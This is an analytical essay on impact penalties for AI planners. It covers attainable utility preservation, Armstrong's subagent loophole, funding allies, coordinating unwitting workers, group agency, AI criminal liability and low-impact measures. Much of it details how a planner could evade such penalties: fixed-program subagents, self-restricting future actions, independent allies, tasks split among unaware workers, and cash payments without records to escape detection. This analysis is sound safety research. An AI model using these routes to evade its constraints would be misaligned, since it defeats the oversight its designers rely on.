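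But time is a poor measure of harm. Bribing a guard to keep a safety inspector out of the garage might take five minutes and incur a penalty of a twelfth of a van, while having an apprentice harmlessly sand doors for a week would incur a penalty of 40 vans. A planner under an hourly penalty would have good reason to look for people who can do a lot for it quickly, such as officials, guards and people with the password to a booking system.

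## Should empowering existing agents count?

A designer could penalize changes in power (how well somebody could achieve various goals if they tried) instead of counting hours or agents. But it is hard to decide whose power to measure. A planner that hires an obedient workforce becomes more powerful itself, while one that gives money to an independent ally makes only the ally more powerful.

### Attainable utility preservation

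In 2020 Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published the best-known penalty on power, attainable utility preservation. It lowers a planner's score for any action that changes the planner's own ability to achieve a range of other goals. Turner told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the penalty is meant to make up for what the designer's goal leaves out. For example, the designer might specify crossing a room but not avoiding damage to the furniture.

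The designer picks some auxiliary goals, numbered 1 to N, and writes each as a reward function. Q_i(a) is the score the planner could expect on goal i if it took action a now and then did whatever was best for goal i. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, give the penalty as:

penalty(a) = Σ |Q_i(a) − Q_i(∅)| / Σ Q_i(∅)

The planner then maximizes its ordinary reward minus a multiple of this penalty. Dividing by Σ Q_i(∅) expresses the change as a share of what the planner could already achieve. The examples below use a single auxiliary goal and omit the division.

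The auxiliary goals don't have to be ones anybody wants, and in the first experiments they were random. A planner that makes a fortune can achieve almost any goal more easily, so the measure should detect the gain even with random goals. It counts losses as well as gains. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which still uses this measure, explains that counting both helps to avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular abilities.

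### The red button and the blue button

Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, found a way around the penalty in a small grid of squares. The planner is a robot that scores 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button. Each turn of delay multiplies the score by γ, a number slightly below 1. The auxiliary goal is the same except that the button is red.

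The planner starts eight moves from the red button, so its attainable utility for red is γ⁸. Nothing changes if the planner does nothing, so the baseline stays at γ⁸. Armstrong first considers a penalty only on gains in ability. Under this rule, the planner incurs no penalty as long as it stays at least eight moves from red.

The short corridor to the blue button runs past the red one, so the planner has to take a winding one, which takes 28 turns. If γ is, for example, 0.95, the planner scores 0.95²⁸, or about 0.24. The parts of a second robot lie next to the planner. That robot could take the short corridor and reach blue in nine turns, for a score of about 0.63. The planner should assemble the second robot if it can do so in fewer than 19 turns without incurring a penalty.

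Halfway down the corridor, the second robot is one move from pressing red. The penalty stays at zero because the formula contains only the planner's ability. The planner is still eight moves away, so its attainable utility is still 0.95⁸, or about 0.66.

The planner avoids the penalty this way only if it can't control the second robot. If the planner could shout "go south!" and the robot obeyed, the planner could get the red button pressed in one turn, so its attainable utility would rise to 0.95 and it would incur a penalty of about 0.29. A fully obedient helper is in effect part of the planner, and the penalty applies to it.

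The planner also has to avoid gaining ability during construction, since a nearly finished robot that it could still reprogram might help it reach the red button. It therefore installs a fixed program before it attaches the legs. Under this program, the robot does nothing until the planner is clearly not heading for the red button, then acts freely within certain limits. One limit is that the robot mustn't press the red button itself. Otherwise, the planner could get the button pressed just by waiting, which would raise the planner's attainable utility.

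Armstrong extended the analysis to other penalties and to two baselines. One compares each action with doing nothing at that step, and the other compares the present with a world in which the planner never acted.

| What the penalty covers | Does a subagent defeat it when the baseline is inaction at each step? | And when the baseline is never having acted? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in a long list of facts about the world | Yes | No |
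| Losses in the planner's ability | Yes | No |
| Gains in the planner's ability | Yes | Mostly |

The first baseline fails every time because the planner can finish the subagent and then do nothing for ever, which makes its action identical to the baseline whatever the subagent does. The second baseline works better, except for gains in ability, which are the main concern with a planner that might become too powerful. Armstrong thought that a planner under attainable utility preservation could "probably" build a suitable subagent in practice.

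### An obedient workforce and an independent ally

Suppose the auxiliary goal in the van example is for the planner to control every spray booth in town within a month. The attainable utility of this goal is the planner's chance of success if it tried, which is 0.2 when it works alone. A staffing agency then makes an offer, open only today, of five hundred people who will do whatever the planner tells them. Accepting raises the chance to 0.7, so the planner incurs a penalty of 0.5. The penalty applies even if the planner only wants painted vans, because the same people could seize the booths.

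The planner could instead finance a booth owner who will paint the vans and also wants to own every booth in town. The money raises the owner's chance of owning them all from 0.2 to 0.7. The owner takes no orders and won't share the booths, so the planner's own chance stays at 0.2.

| Plan | Planner's attainable utility | Owner's attainable utility | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire the obedient workforce | 0.2 → 0.7 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.5 |
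| Fund the independent owner | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.2 → 0.7 | 0 |

The penalty depends on how the auxiliary goal is worded. If the goal were that *somebody* controls all the booths, the planner could achieve it by funding the owner and waiting, and would incur the full 0.5 penalty. The same limit stops Armstrong's second robot from pressing red. A designer who guesses what an ally will do can catch this by listing it as an auxiliary goal, but a random list of goals will probably miss it.

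Giving something away can also reduce the planner's own abilities. In one of Armstrong's variations, a robot that gives its only legs to an independent subagent can no longer reach the red button, so a penalty on losses applies. If giving the owner money lowered the planner's own chance from 0.2 to 0.15, the penalty would be 0.05, a tenth of the owner's gain. Sharing knowledge doesn't cause even that much loss, because the planner keeps what it teaches.

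The penalty for hiring the workforce would be much smaller than the table shows if the agency's offer were still open tomorrow. Q_i(∅) assumes that the planner does nothing now but acts as well as possible afterwards, so a planner that did nothing today could accept the offer tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.99 a day, its attainable utility without hiring today would be 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.693, and the penalty for hiring today would be only 0.007. The other baseline has the same problem, because a planner that had never acted could also start hiring. In an ordinary labour market, therefore, attainable utility preservation has much the same gap as the creation penalty, because the baseline already includes the planner's ability to hire people.

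### How people differ from built subagents

Nobody can program a booth owner to do nothing until the planner has shown that it isn't trying to get the booths. The owner might start taking the planner's advice out of gratitude, which would increase the planner's ability and its penalty. When there are many auxiliary goals, Armstrong's subagent has to leave the planner's ability unchanged for all of them at once, and no contract could get a person to do that precisely.

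On the other hand, a planner that funds an existing person skips the delicate part of Armstrong's construction, which is assembling a capable helper without becoming more capable along the way. People are also already independent, so the planner only has to avoid gaining control of them, for instance by making a gift with no conditions.

Naiff and Goel remark that a planner could convince a human to do its bidding instead of creating a subagent, and they treat subagents as one symptom of a more general problem. How much a convinced human adds to the penalty depends on what they would do for the planner. Someone who would carry out any order makes the planner better at every auxiliary goal, while someone who believes in pink vans but in nothing else the planner might want hardly changes its ability to achieve those goals.

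A designer can at least define the power that a planner gives to a person, such as a booth owner, because it makes sense to ask what a person could achieve if they tried. That question doesn't always make sense for a subagent. Armstrong considered adding the subagent's ability to the penalty but saw that the subagent could be as mindless as a rolling boulder.

### Turner's replies

A reader of Armstrong's post suggested that the loophole exists because the penalty doesn't distinguish between humans and subagents. The reader asked who is responsible if Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. People settle such questions with complicated rules about age and accountability, and the reader expected that a robust penalty would need something similar. Turner called responsibility "a red herring in impact measurement". On this view, impact is a change in somebody's ability to achieve their goals,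 and measuring it doesn't require assigning blame.

This reply doesn't address the funded owner. If impact means a change in ability, then raising the owner's chance from 0.2 to 0.7 is a large impact, and the formula leaves it out. Turner originally used the planner's ability as a stand-in for people's, partly because people's ability is harder to calculate, but the stand-in fails when the planner gives power away.

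Turner's other reply changes the penalty by making the planner's own goal the auxiliary goal. A planner has a reason to build a subagent only if the subagent helps with that goal, but this help also makes the planner better able to achieve the goal, which incurs a penalty. The planner can't separate the help from the penalty the way Armstrong's robot could separate blue from red.

Armstrong answered that the planner could program the subagent to waste a turn if it was ready early. Finishing the subagent would then bring no measurable gain over pausing for a turn, and afterwards the planner could do nothing without penalty. Turner agreed that a planner that can restrict its own future actions can undermine the penalty, but doubted that the problem was insurmountable. This should be harder to do with people, because they don't reliably waste time when asked.

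So the second reply does cover funding the owner, but only to the extent that the owner helps with the vans. Suppose today is the planner's last chance to act. If it does nothing, the chance that the vans get painted is 0.2. Buying paint raises this to 0.95, and funding the owner raises it to 0.96. The penalties are these increases, 0.75 and 0.76. Turner's version also divides both by what the best available action would gain, which doesn't change their order. The penalty for buying paint is therefore almost the same as the penalty for funding an owner who may soon own every booth in town.

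Turner has since become sceptical of the framework behind both replies, and has added a warning to these proposals that they wrongly treat reward functions as goals. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reward mainly shapes how a system thinks during training, and that trained systems won't come to value reward for its own sake. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagreed and argued that many kinds of learning algorithms do optimize for reward.

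The dispute affects some uses of the penalty more than others. Q_i still measures what a planner could achieve, whether or not any agent is pursuing the reward. A planner that scores each plan and picks the highest will respond to the penalty as the formula specifies. If a designer instead subtracts the penalty from the reward during training, the system might learn to avoid power, or just some narrower habit that happened to keep the penalty low.

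### Penalizing anybody's gain in power

A wider rule would penalize the planner when any agent gains power, not only the planner itself:

score(plan) = V(plan) − κ × Σ max(0, A_j(plan) − A_j(baseline))

A_j is the attainable utility of agent j, the sum runs over the planner and every existing agent, and κ (kappa) sets the size of the penalty. Neither this penalty nor the goal-change rule for directed workers is a published proposal. Funding the owner now adds 0.5 to the sum, the same as hiring the obedient workforce.

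The rule also penalizes many ordinary acts of kindness. A free course that makes 1,000 people more capable by 0.01 each adds 10 to the sum, twenty times as much as the funded owner. Curing someone who was too ill to pursue any goal might raise what they can achieve from zero to 0.2, so the rule penalizes a planner more for curing three such patients than for funding the owner. It penalizes charity too, because a small gift probably does more to change what a poor person can do than what a rich person can do.

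Wages also add to the penalty. If each of the five hundred workers gains 0.001 from being paid, the total penalty for the workforce doubles from 0.5 to 1, and the planner could bring it back to 0.5 by not paying them.

The choice of baseline can make this worse. Naiff and Goel describe an "offsetting" problem, in which a penalty that compares the present with a world where the planner never acted gives the planner a reason to reverse what it has done. The three patients are still ill in that world, so under the wider rule the planner could reduce its penalty by making them ill again. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes this incentive, but then the planner can fund the owner in stages too small to notice, or exploit the fact that it could always fund the owner tomorrow.

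Removing the baseline is even worse. The reader who asked about Carl considered deleting Q_i(∅) from Turner's formula, and pointed out that the planner would then have an incentive to stop any human from becoming too good at the auxiliary goal. The wider rule would create the same incentive, since the planner could lower its penalty by holding back people it had never helped.

A threshold would exempt most acts of kindness. If the designer penalized only gains that left someone above 0.5, the penalty would apply to funding the owner but not to helping the patients and students. However, the planner could avoid the penalty by raising fifty owners to 0.45 each, and the rule would also penalize helping a newly elected mayor.

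### Penalizing losses instead

Much of the worry about the funded owner concerns what other people may lose. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) found that helping one person often reduces another's influence. They trained simulated assistants to help a user on a five-by-five grid that also contained a bystander. They measured how much the bystander's actions influenced the state of the grid three steps later, and compared this with the bystander's influence when the assistant moved at random. Across 400 layouts and two training goals, the bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 per cent of layouts, depending on the conditions.

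The highest and lowest rates of disempowerment both came from assistants that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three turns. An assistant that guessed the user's goal and worked towards it disempowered the bystander in 96 per cent of layouts, while one that tried to increase the user's general influence disempowered the bystander in 27 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that the first assistant froze the bystander to stop movements it treated as interference. None of the assistants had any reason to harm the bystander, and a penalty on the planner's own ability wouldn't measure the bystander's loss.

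The obvious remedy is to count the bystander's influence too. The researchers trained an assistant to increase the combined influence of both people. Of the 106 layouts where the earlier assistant had caused the bystander a loss, the bystander gained in 52 per cent and saw no significant change in the rest. But the user did considerably worse. Yang and colleagues also note that there is no correct way to weight one person against another.

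Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a set of weights, for an AI system whose purpose is to increase people's power. They measure a person's power in bits, so that somebody who can reliably choose between two outcomes has 1 bit, and somebody who can choose among 32 has 5. If I_h is the power of person h, the power of the whole group is:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I_h)

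The number ξ (xi) controls how strongly the measure favours the least powerful. With ξ = 1, two booth owners with 1 bit each have a combined P of 0. Giving 4 more bits to one owner raises P to 0.91, while giving 2 more to each raises it to 2, so P is higher when power is spread out. Heitzig and Potham think power might plausibly rise in proportion to money when people can pay others to act in their favour, in which case their system would generally divide money equally.

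A designer could adapt this by penalizing only plans that lower P. Teaching and medicine usually raise P and would incur no penalty. Funding an owner would incur a penalty only if others lost enough. For example, if the funded owner rose from 1 bit to 5 and drove the other owner out of business, down to 0 bits, P would fall from 0 to −0.04. No gain for the funded owner could bring P back to 0.

A fall of 0.04 is too small to discourage much, but the designer can raise ξ. With ξ = 2, the same plan lowers P from 1 to almost 0. A higher ξ also makes the planner refuse more plans in which somebody loses a little and many others gain. Heitzig and Potham accept strong protection for the least powerful because, they argue, people have minimal individual rights, though they acknowledge that it may seem extreme.

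Their measure doesn't settle the case of the funded owner, because they didn't investigate people's ability to influence each other's power, which is what makes a rich ally dangerous. If the planner's model of the world doesn't predict that the owner will squeeze out rivals, P won't fall and there will be no penalty. They also warn that their system might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. A designer would therefore still need to limit the planner's own ability.

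### Independence can wear away

An ally who is independent on the day of the gift may not stay that way. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who follows some share of an AI adviser's advice. At a share of 0 the adviser has no influence, and at 1 it acts directly through the person. This puts the independent ally and the obedient worker at opposite ends of one scale. Each message can build reliance, which fades when the adviser stops cultivating it:

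next share = (1 − δ) × share + η × (1 − share)

Here δ (delta) is how fast reliance fades and η (eta) is how strongly each message builds it. With δ at 0.05 and η at 0.2, a booth owner's reliance rises from 0 to 0.2 after one message, 0.35 after two and 0.46 after three, and eventually settles at 0.8. If the planner's chance of controlling the booths rose linearly with reliance, from 0.2 at no reliance to 0.7 at full obedience, that chance would settle at 0.6.

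Oberman proves that, if the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, a larger share never increases what the person can guarantee for themselves regardless of the advice. The adviser's own power never falls as the share grows. A check on the day of the gift would miss this. The incentive to build reliance can also appear suddenly. In one of Oberman's examples, an adviser that seeks approval never builds reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen.

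### Which kind of power?

Yang and colleagues measure influence over what happens next, while Heitzig and Potham measure the ability to achieve goals. Somebody who can choose among 1,024 shades of pink has 10 bits of influence, but may be no better able to get what they want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant that maximizes influence can prefer this kind of useless choice to one that lets a person achieve every goal they might have. In their simulations, the measures they compared agreed on the best situation only about half the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of these measures is a safe objective by itself.

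AI developers already restrict some kinds of empowerment without a formula. Anthropic prohibits help with the illegitimate concentration of power, and OpenAI prohibits help with eroding civic participation, according to *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how much language models help users who want to shift power. A rule about legitimacy can allow teaching, medicine and an elected mayor while ruling out a scheme to shut rivals out of every spray booth. But it requires the planner to judge what the booth owner intends and whether the owner's methods are fair, and Turner designed attainable utility preservation to work without such judgements.

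## Should coordinating existing agents count?

By coordinating its recruits, a planner can get results that none of them could produce alone, even if it gives each one little money and few orders. Suppose a planner wants to control all ten spray booths in a town. It hires ten people who don't know about each other and asks each to rent one booth for a year. Renting a booth is an ordinary errand, and each person assumes the planner has vans to paint. Once all ten booths are rented, the other painters in town have nowhere to work.

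The creation penalty for this plan is zero, because all ten people exist in the baseline. An hourly penalty for directing people would hardly discourage it either. If each of the ten errands took half an hour, a rate of one van per hour would add a penalty of only five vans. So a designer might ask whether the ten people together make up an eleventh agent that didn't exist before.

### Ten errands, one plan

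Each of the ten people individually passes the causal test, because each would turn down the job if the pay were no longer worth the effort. But none of them adapts to the goal of the plan. If somebody opens an eleventh booth on the edge of town, the original ten leases no longer give the planner full control, but the ten people carry on as before because nobody has told them what the leases are for.

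As a group they do adapt, as long as the planner keeps reassigning the work. The planner notices the new booth and sends one of them to rent it. Someone who saw the leases but not the planner might conclude that the group wanted every booth in town. The thermometer in Kenton and colleagues' example looks like a decision for the same reason when the model leaves out its blueprint. Once the modeller adds the planner's list of assignments, it is clear that the ten respond only to the list, and follow it the same way whether the town has ten booths or eleven.

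So the ten adapt to the goal only in combination with the planner, much as a thermostat adapts to a rewired heater only in combination with its designers. That combination is hard to count as a new agent, because it is the old planner with ten others carrying out its plans.

### Two agents or one?

Leaving out the planner gives the wrong answer here, but a model with less detail can also be accurate. Kenton and colleagues' learning system, which counts as either one agent or two, shows why. It is an actor-critic system, in which the critic predicts the reward from each available action and the actor uses these predictions to choose one. If A is the chosen action, Q(A) the prediction for it and R the reward that follows, the two parts have these utilities:

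- actor: Q(A)
- critic: −(R − Q(A))²

Suppose the critic predicts 5 for going left and 8 for going right. The actor goes right. If the reward is 6, the critic scores −(6 − 8)² = −4, and would have done better with a lower prediction.

In this detailed model, the actor's goal is a high prediction and the critic's goal is an accurate one, so neither agent values reward for its own sake. The coarser model leaves out the predictions and has a single agent, which chooses actions to get reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate, but the coarser one makes it easier to see that the system has a reason to control its surroundings. A designer who modelled only the critic as an agent could wrongly conclude that the system wasn't trying to influence the reward.

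Like the actor and critic, the ten renters have an aim that is visible only when we look at them together. But the actor and critic pursue reward without a third party directing them, while the renters stop pursuing the booths as soon as the planner stops assigning work. This suggests a rule for choosing the level of detail: a group counts as an agent only if it would keep adapting to its goal without the planner.

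### When is a group an agent?

Philosophers have long asked whether companies, courts and states are agents. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some of them are. According to List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an agent must represent how things are, have goals for how they should be, and be able to act on its surroundings in light of both. A company could meet these conditions through its accounts, its business plan and the work of its staff.

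List takes this literally because social scientists can't explain some groups' behaviour without it. Economists, for example, explain a firm's behaviour by treating the firm as a single agent that maximizes profit. If they can't explain it otherwise, that is a provisional reason to believe the firm is an agent. The same reasoning excludes many other groups, such as pedestrians who happen to be on the same street. It also excludes workers on strike and villagers who cooperate on a public project, even if they share an intention. The ten renters have less in common than the strikers, since they don't know they are doing anything together.

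A group agent can also reach conclusions that its members reject. Suppose three managers agree that their company should rent another booth only if it is affordable, safe and needed. Each manager doubts a different condition and accepts the other two, so all three would vote no if asked directly about the rental. But if they vote on each condition separately, every condition passes by two to one, and the company rents the booth.

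List and Pettit proved that this kind of problem is hard to avoid. No method of combining yes-or-no judgements can do all of the following:

- accept any consistent set of views from the members;
- always give the group a complete and consistent set of views;
- count every member equally;
- treat every question in the same way.

Any three are possible together. List and Pettit prefer to give up the last by letting the group settle some questions before others, as the managers did with their three conditions. The members' views as a whole then determine the group's views, but the group's answer to a question may differ from what most members think about it.

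A review of *Group Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the members, or at least some individuals, still choose the procedure. If the managers decided to vote on the conditions separately, the unwanted booth is still their doing. This is a good reason not to treat the company as mysterious, but choosing a procedure is different from controlling everything that follows from it. The objection also helps identify who created the group. Pettit describes corporate persons as "made, not born", and the philosopher Leo Townsend points out that this raises the question of who makes them. If a planner writes the company's rules and appoints its managers, the company was made in large part by the planner.

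Scholars still dispute whether groups exist at all. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's account with one based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how individuals come to share intentions. A designer doesn't need to settle that dispute to check whether a group would keep adapting without the planner.

### A company that runs itself

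Suppose the planner founds a company instead of assigning the ten errands itself. It gives the company a budget and the purpose of controlling every spray booth in town, and it appoints three managers, who hire the same ten renters.

| What happens | Ten people assigned by the planner | Company with its own managers |
|---|---|---|
| A new booth opens | Nobody rents it unless the planner reassigns somebody | The managers send somebody to rent it |
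| A renter quits | The planner has to find a replacement | The managers hire a replacement |
| Somebody switches off the planner | The leases run out after a year | The managers renew the leases |

Applying the causal test only to individuals gives a penalty of zero, because all thirteen people exist in the baseline. If the test is applied to the company as a whole, the company counts as an agent because it adapts to the number of booths without the planner's help. It doesn't exist in the baseline, so the penalty is λ.

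Founding a company like this has a stronger claim to count as creation than any other way of using existing people. The company is new, it pursues the goal that the planner gave it, and it carries on after the planner has stopped. Designers worry about subagents for the same reasons. A neighbour persuaded to join a campaign may also carry on alone, but the neighbour already existed, and the campaign ends if they lose interest. The company, by contrast, can replace anyone who leaves, including a manager.

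The company's human managers probably make it less dangerous than a program with the same goal. That is an argument for a smaller penalty, but the company is still a new agent.

This penalty would have mixed effects. In the example with 60 vans, hiring contractors scores 42. If the planner organized them into a self-running company and λ were 100, the score would fall to −58, so the planner would coordinate the contractors itself. Switching off the planner would then also stop the coordination, which is an advantage. But the penalty could also remove the only people in a position to report a harmful plan, because a company's managers would know the whole plan, while people who each do one errand may know almost nothing. At the 5 per cent reporting rate assumed earlier, the chance that at least one of three managers would report such a plan is about 14 per cent.

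### Clubs, firms and charities

People often start organizations, and most are harmless. Suppose a planner helps some customers who like pink vans start a club with a committee, a bank account and a yearly rally. The club will soon run without the planner, so it counts as a new agent and incurs the same penalty as the company that rents every booth in town.

A designer could set a lower λ for groups, but this would also reduce the penalty for forming dangerous ones. With a penalty of 5 for each new group, organizing the contractors into a company would score 37, far more than the 4 for working alone. The test may be right to count both the club and the company as new agents, but the number of new agents is a poor measure of how much harm they can do.

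A planner could also avoid the penalty by taking over an existing firm. It could buy a van-hire business, change its purpose to renting spray booths and leave the old managers in charge. The firm exists in the baseline, so the penalty is zero. This is the same gap as the one for hiring people. It is hard to close by treating a firm as new whenever its purpose changes, because that rule would also count a bakery that starts delivering groceries as a new firm.

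People often start charities intending the work to outlast their own involvement. A food bank that closed as soon as its founder stopped managing it would be worse than one that found a new manager. So although independence from the planner is a good sign that something new exists, it is not by itself a good reason to discourage creating it.

One reason to treat a planner differently from a human founder is that a planner that founds a harmful charity can't appear in court to answer for it, as a human could. List argues that founders and institutional designers can bear some responsibility for what a group agent does, and that authorities can also sanction the group itself, for example through its assets or its permission to operate.

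### Innocent agents

In English law, an innocent agent is a person who performs a criminal act for another without the knowledge or intent that would make them guilty. The law treats the act as the planner's own, so the planner is guilty as the perpetrator, not as an accessory. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) illustrates this with the case of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. Unaware of the poison, she ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child.

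This fits the result for the ten renters. If ten people unwittingly carried out parts of a crime, a court would attribute their acts to whoever had used them, not to a new culprit made up of all ten. A company, by contrast, is itself a legal person. Some areas of American law treat a company and its employees as a single actor, so they can't conspire with one another.

Krook applies the doctrine to AI systems that divide a criminal plan into lawful-looking tasks and hire a different person online for each one. The workers' liability is much the same as under a human planner. A worker who knows nothing about the crime is innocent, but one who knows its essential features can be guilty as an accessory, even if nobody can convict the planner. Deliberately not asking questions may count as knowing.

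### When nobody can prosecute the planner

Innocent agency shifts responsibility from the workers to the human planner who used them. If the planner is an AI, there may be nobody to shift it to because, as Krook explains, an AI system lacks the legal personhood, capacity and guilty mind that a conviction requires.

A user who deliberately orders a crime is still guilty. Responsibility is harder to assign when a user asks an AI system to make a lot of money and later discovers that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user didn't intend the crime, the developer may not have foreseen it, and the workers may not have known about it. Krook uses Andreas Matthias's term "responsibility gap" for harm like this, which nobody has to answer for.

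Krook considers five scenarios and four parties in each: the user, the AI system, the developer and the worker. Of the 20 combinations, one leads to clear liability, ten depend on what the party knew or intended or on whether they were negligent, and nine lead to no liability. These figures make the gap look wider than it is, because five of the nine are for the AI system, one in each scenario. Each party is also counted separately, so a result of no liability for one party doesn't mean that nobody is liable for the crime. A worker who knew about the crime could be liable in any of the five scenarios.

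The scenarios are hypothetical, but Krook also discusses a real case of encouragement. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II after telling a companion chatbot about the plan and receiving encouraging replies. Krook thinks a human who replied the same way would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge accepted that the chatbot had influenced Chail, but noted that he intended to kill before the conversations began, according to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*. Chail knew the plan, so there was at least one person to convict, but there may be no one to convict if a plan consists entirely of innocent errands.

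Punishing the AI system wouldn't help much. Krook points out that if the authorities banned one copy, a user could start another, and that banning the whole model would also affect copies that had done nothing wrong. A designer therefore can't rely much on the threat of punishment to restrain the planner, which strengthens the case for discouraging harmful coordination through the planner's own score.

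Krook proposes making users and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and expects that courts may eventually require workers to take reasonable care when an AI system hires them. Such a duty would give the ten renters a reason to ask what the leases were for. But it could be unfair when the user is anonymous. A worker may then be the only person the police can identify, and Krook warns that the police would have a strong incentive to hold that worker responsible.

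A company gives a court another party to hold responsible, which complicates the case for penalizing a planner that founds one. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that some organized groups can bear responsibility beyond that of their members, which supports civil and even criminal liability for companies. To avoid a penalty for founding a company, the planner might hire ten unwitting people instead, and the victims would then have no company to sue.

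But a company might not close the gap either. Krook notes that when a crime requires a particular state of mind, English courts generally look for it in a senior person who represents the company's "controlling mind and will". If the planner makes the decisions and the human directors only sign the papers, there may be no such person. Australian law could work better, because a court can infer a company's state of mind from its systems, policies and practices, but a fine would still have little effect on a company with no money.

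List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can act as moral agents or somebody has agreed to take on liability for them. For a planner that hires people, this could mean that a named company accepts responsibility for whatever the planner's recruits unknowingly do. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral agency is too demanding given the technical difficulties. It adds that liability agreements can plausibly fill the gap only by relying on claims about group responsibility that need their own justification.

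## What could replace or repair the penalty?

A designer who wants to restrain hiring as well as building has at least five rules to choose from:

1. Charge for creation only, at λ for each new agent.
2. Charge for directing as well, for each existing agent who would serve a different goal if the planner had one.
3. Charge for any agent's gain in power, whether or not the planner directs that agent.
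4. Charge for overall impact, whoever brings it about.
5. Require a person's approval before the planner recruits anybody.

The impact rule differs most from the creation penalty, because it never asks what counts as an agent.

### Limiting influence instead of defining helpers

In a 2015 post on subagents, Armstrong leaned towards limiting what a planner's helpers can influence instead of defining what a helper is. If a planner may change only what happens in one garage, that limit applies whether it acts directly, through a program or through a painter, so it gains nothing by disguising its helpers.

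Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a way to measure those results. The planner maximizes:

U = u − μR

Here u is the value of the task, R is the planner's impact on the world, and μ is the weight on impact (no longer the penalty for each directed person). u has an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach, such as 60 painted vans, so that the planner can't use a huge gain to justify a huge impact.

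R compares the world with one in which nobody managed to switch the planner on. The planner will take that possibility seriously only if it has some chance of happening. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sending the start signal through a wire that crosses an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The planner then compares what it expects if the signal gets through (X) with what it expects if the signal is blocked (¬X). Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest sealing the planner in a box where nobody can see whether it is on, so that any visible difference comes from its decisions and not from its existence.

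The two worlds will always differ in the position of some atoms, so the comparison needs a coarser description. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if all these values match. Writing V(w) for the list of values in world w, one version of the measure is:

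R = the largest value, over all w, of |P(V(w) | X) − P(V(w) | ¬X)|

Suppose the only variable is whether a customer can find a free spray booth on Thursday. The probability that they can is 0.9 if the planner is off, 0.88 if it books one booth and 0.2 if it fills every booth in town. R is 0.02 for booking one booth and 0.7 for filling them all, whether the planner fills them by launching a program or by hiring ten people to rent them.

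The variables don't have to matter in themselves, because the hope is that a planner can't gain great power without disturbing some of them. The designer has to leave out variables that depend directly on the planner being on, such as its own electricity use. Effects that the planner can't predict don't count, even if they are large. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and the voter's changed mood decides a very close election, which the system couldn't have foreseen.

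Taking the largest difference works badly when there are many variables. Imagine 40 independent yes-or-no variables, each with a 50 per cent chance of "yes" if the planner is off and 60 per cent if it is on. The planner has shifted all 40, but each exact combination is so unlikely that no combination's probability changes by more than about 1.3 in a billion. Adding up all the differences and halving the total gives about 0.47, which reflects the change much better. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of their formula, and a designer would probably need one.

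The choice of variables also matters. Naiff and Goel recount an example in which a planner slightly unbalances the Earth, which displaces the planets over a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing everybody would be trivial in comparison. A designer therefore needs some idea of what people care about. Naiff and Goel think this is easier than specifying people's values in full, because people who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it is a big change.

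Armstrong and Levinstein also consider measuring how hard the planner would be to detect. R would then depend on how much data about the future an ideal observer would need to tell whether the planner had been on. This measure would work badly for hiring, because a planner could lower R by paying contractors in cash, keeping no records and asking everyone not to talk.

### Five rules and six cases

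The table shows whether each rule would discourage a planner in six cases. In the last column, "yes" means the planner needs approval. The table assumes the designer has fixed the agent test so that it counts a built optimizer as separate from the planner.

| Case | Creation only | Creation and directing | Any agent's power | Overall impact | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building an optimizer | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes | No |
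| Hiring a plumber | No | Depends | Slightly | Depends | Yes |
| Commanding a large workforce | No | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes |
| Persuading an independent ally | No | Depends | No | Depends | Depends |
| Funding a group | Depends | Depends | Yes | Depends | Depends |
| Splitting a task among unaware workers | No | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes |

A creation penalty applies to funding a group only if the money creates a group that counts as a new agent. Adding a penalty for directing agents would cover grants to existing groups whose conditions depend on the planner's goal, but not unconditional gifts.

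Whether the penalty for directing other agents covers the hired plumber depends on which alternative goals the designer considers. For the recruited ally, it depends on when the designer imagines the goal changing.

The power rule penalizes creating an optimizer that obeys the planner, because the optimizer makes the planner more powerful. It may not penalize creating an independent one, because it adds up gains in power only for the planner and agents that already exist. A designer could fix this by including new agents in the sum and treating their baseline power as zero. The penalty for hiring the workforce or the unaware workers is small if the planner could hire the same people tomorrow. Hiring the plumber brings a slight penalty because wages make people slightly more powerful. Persuading the ally brings none, because it changes what the ally wants and not what the ally can achieve.

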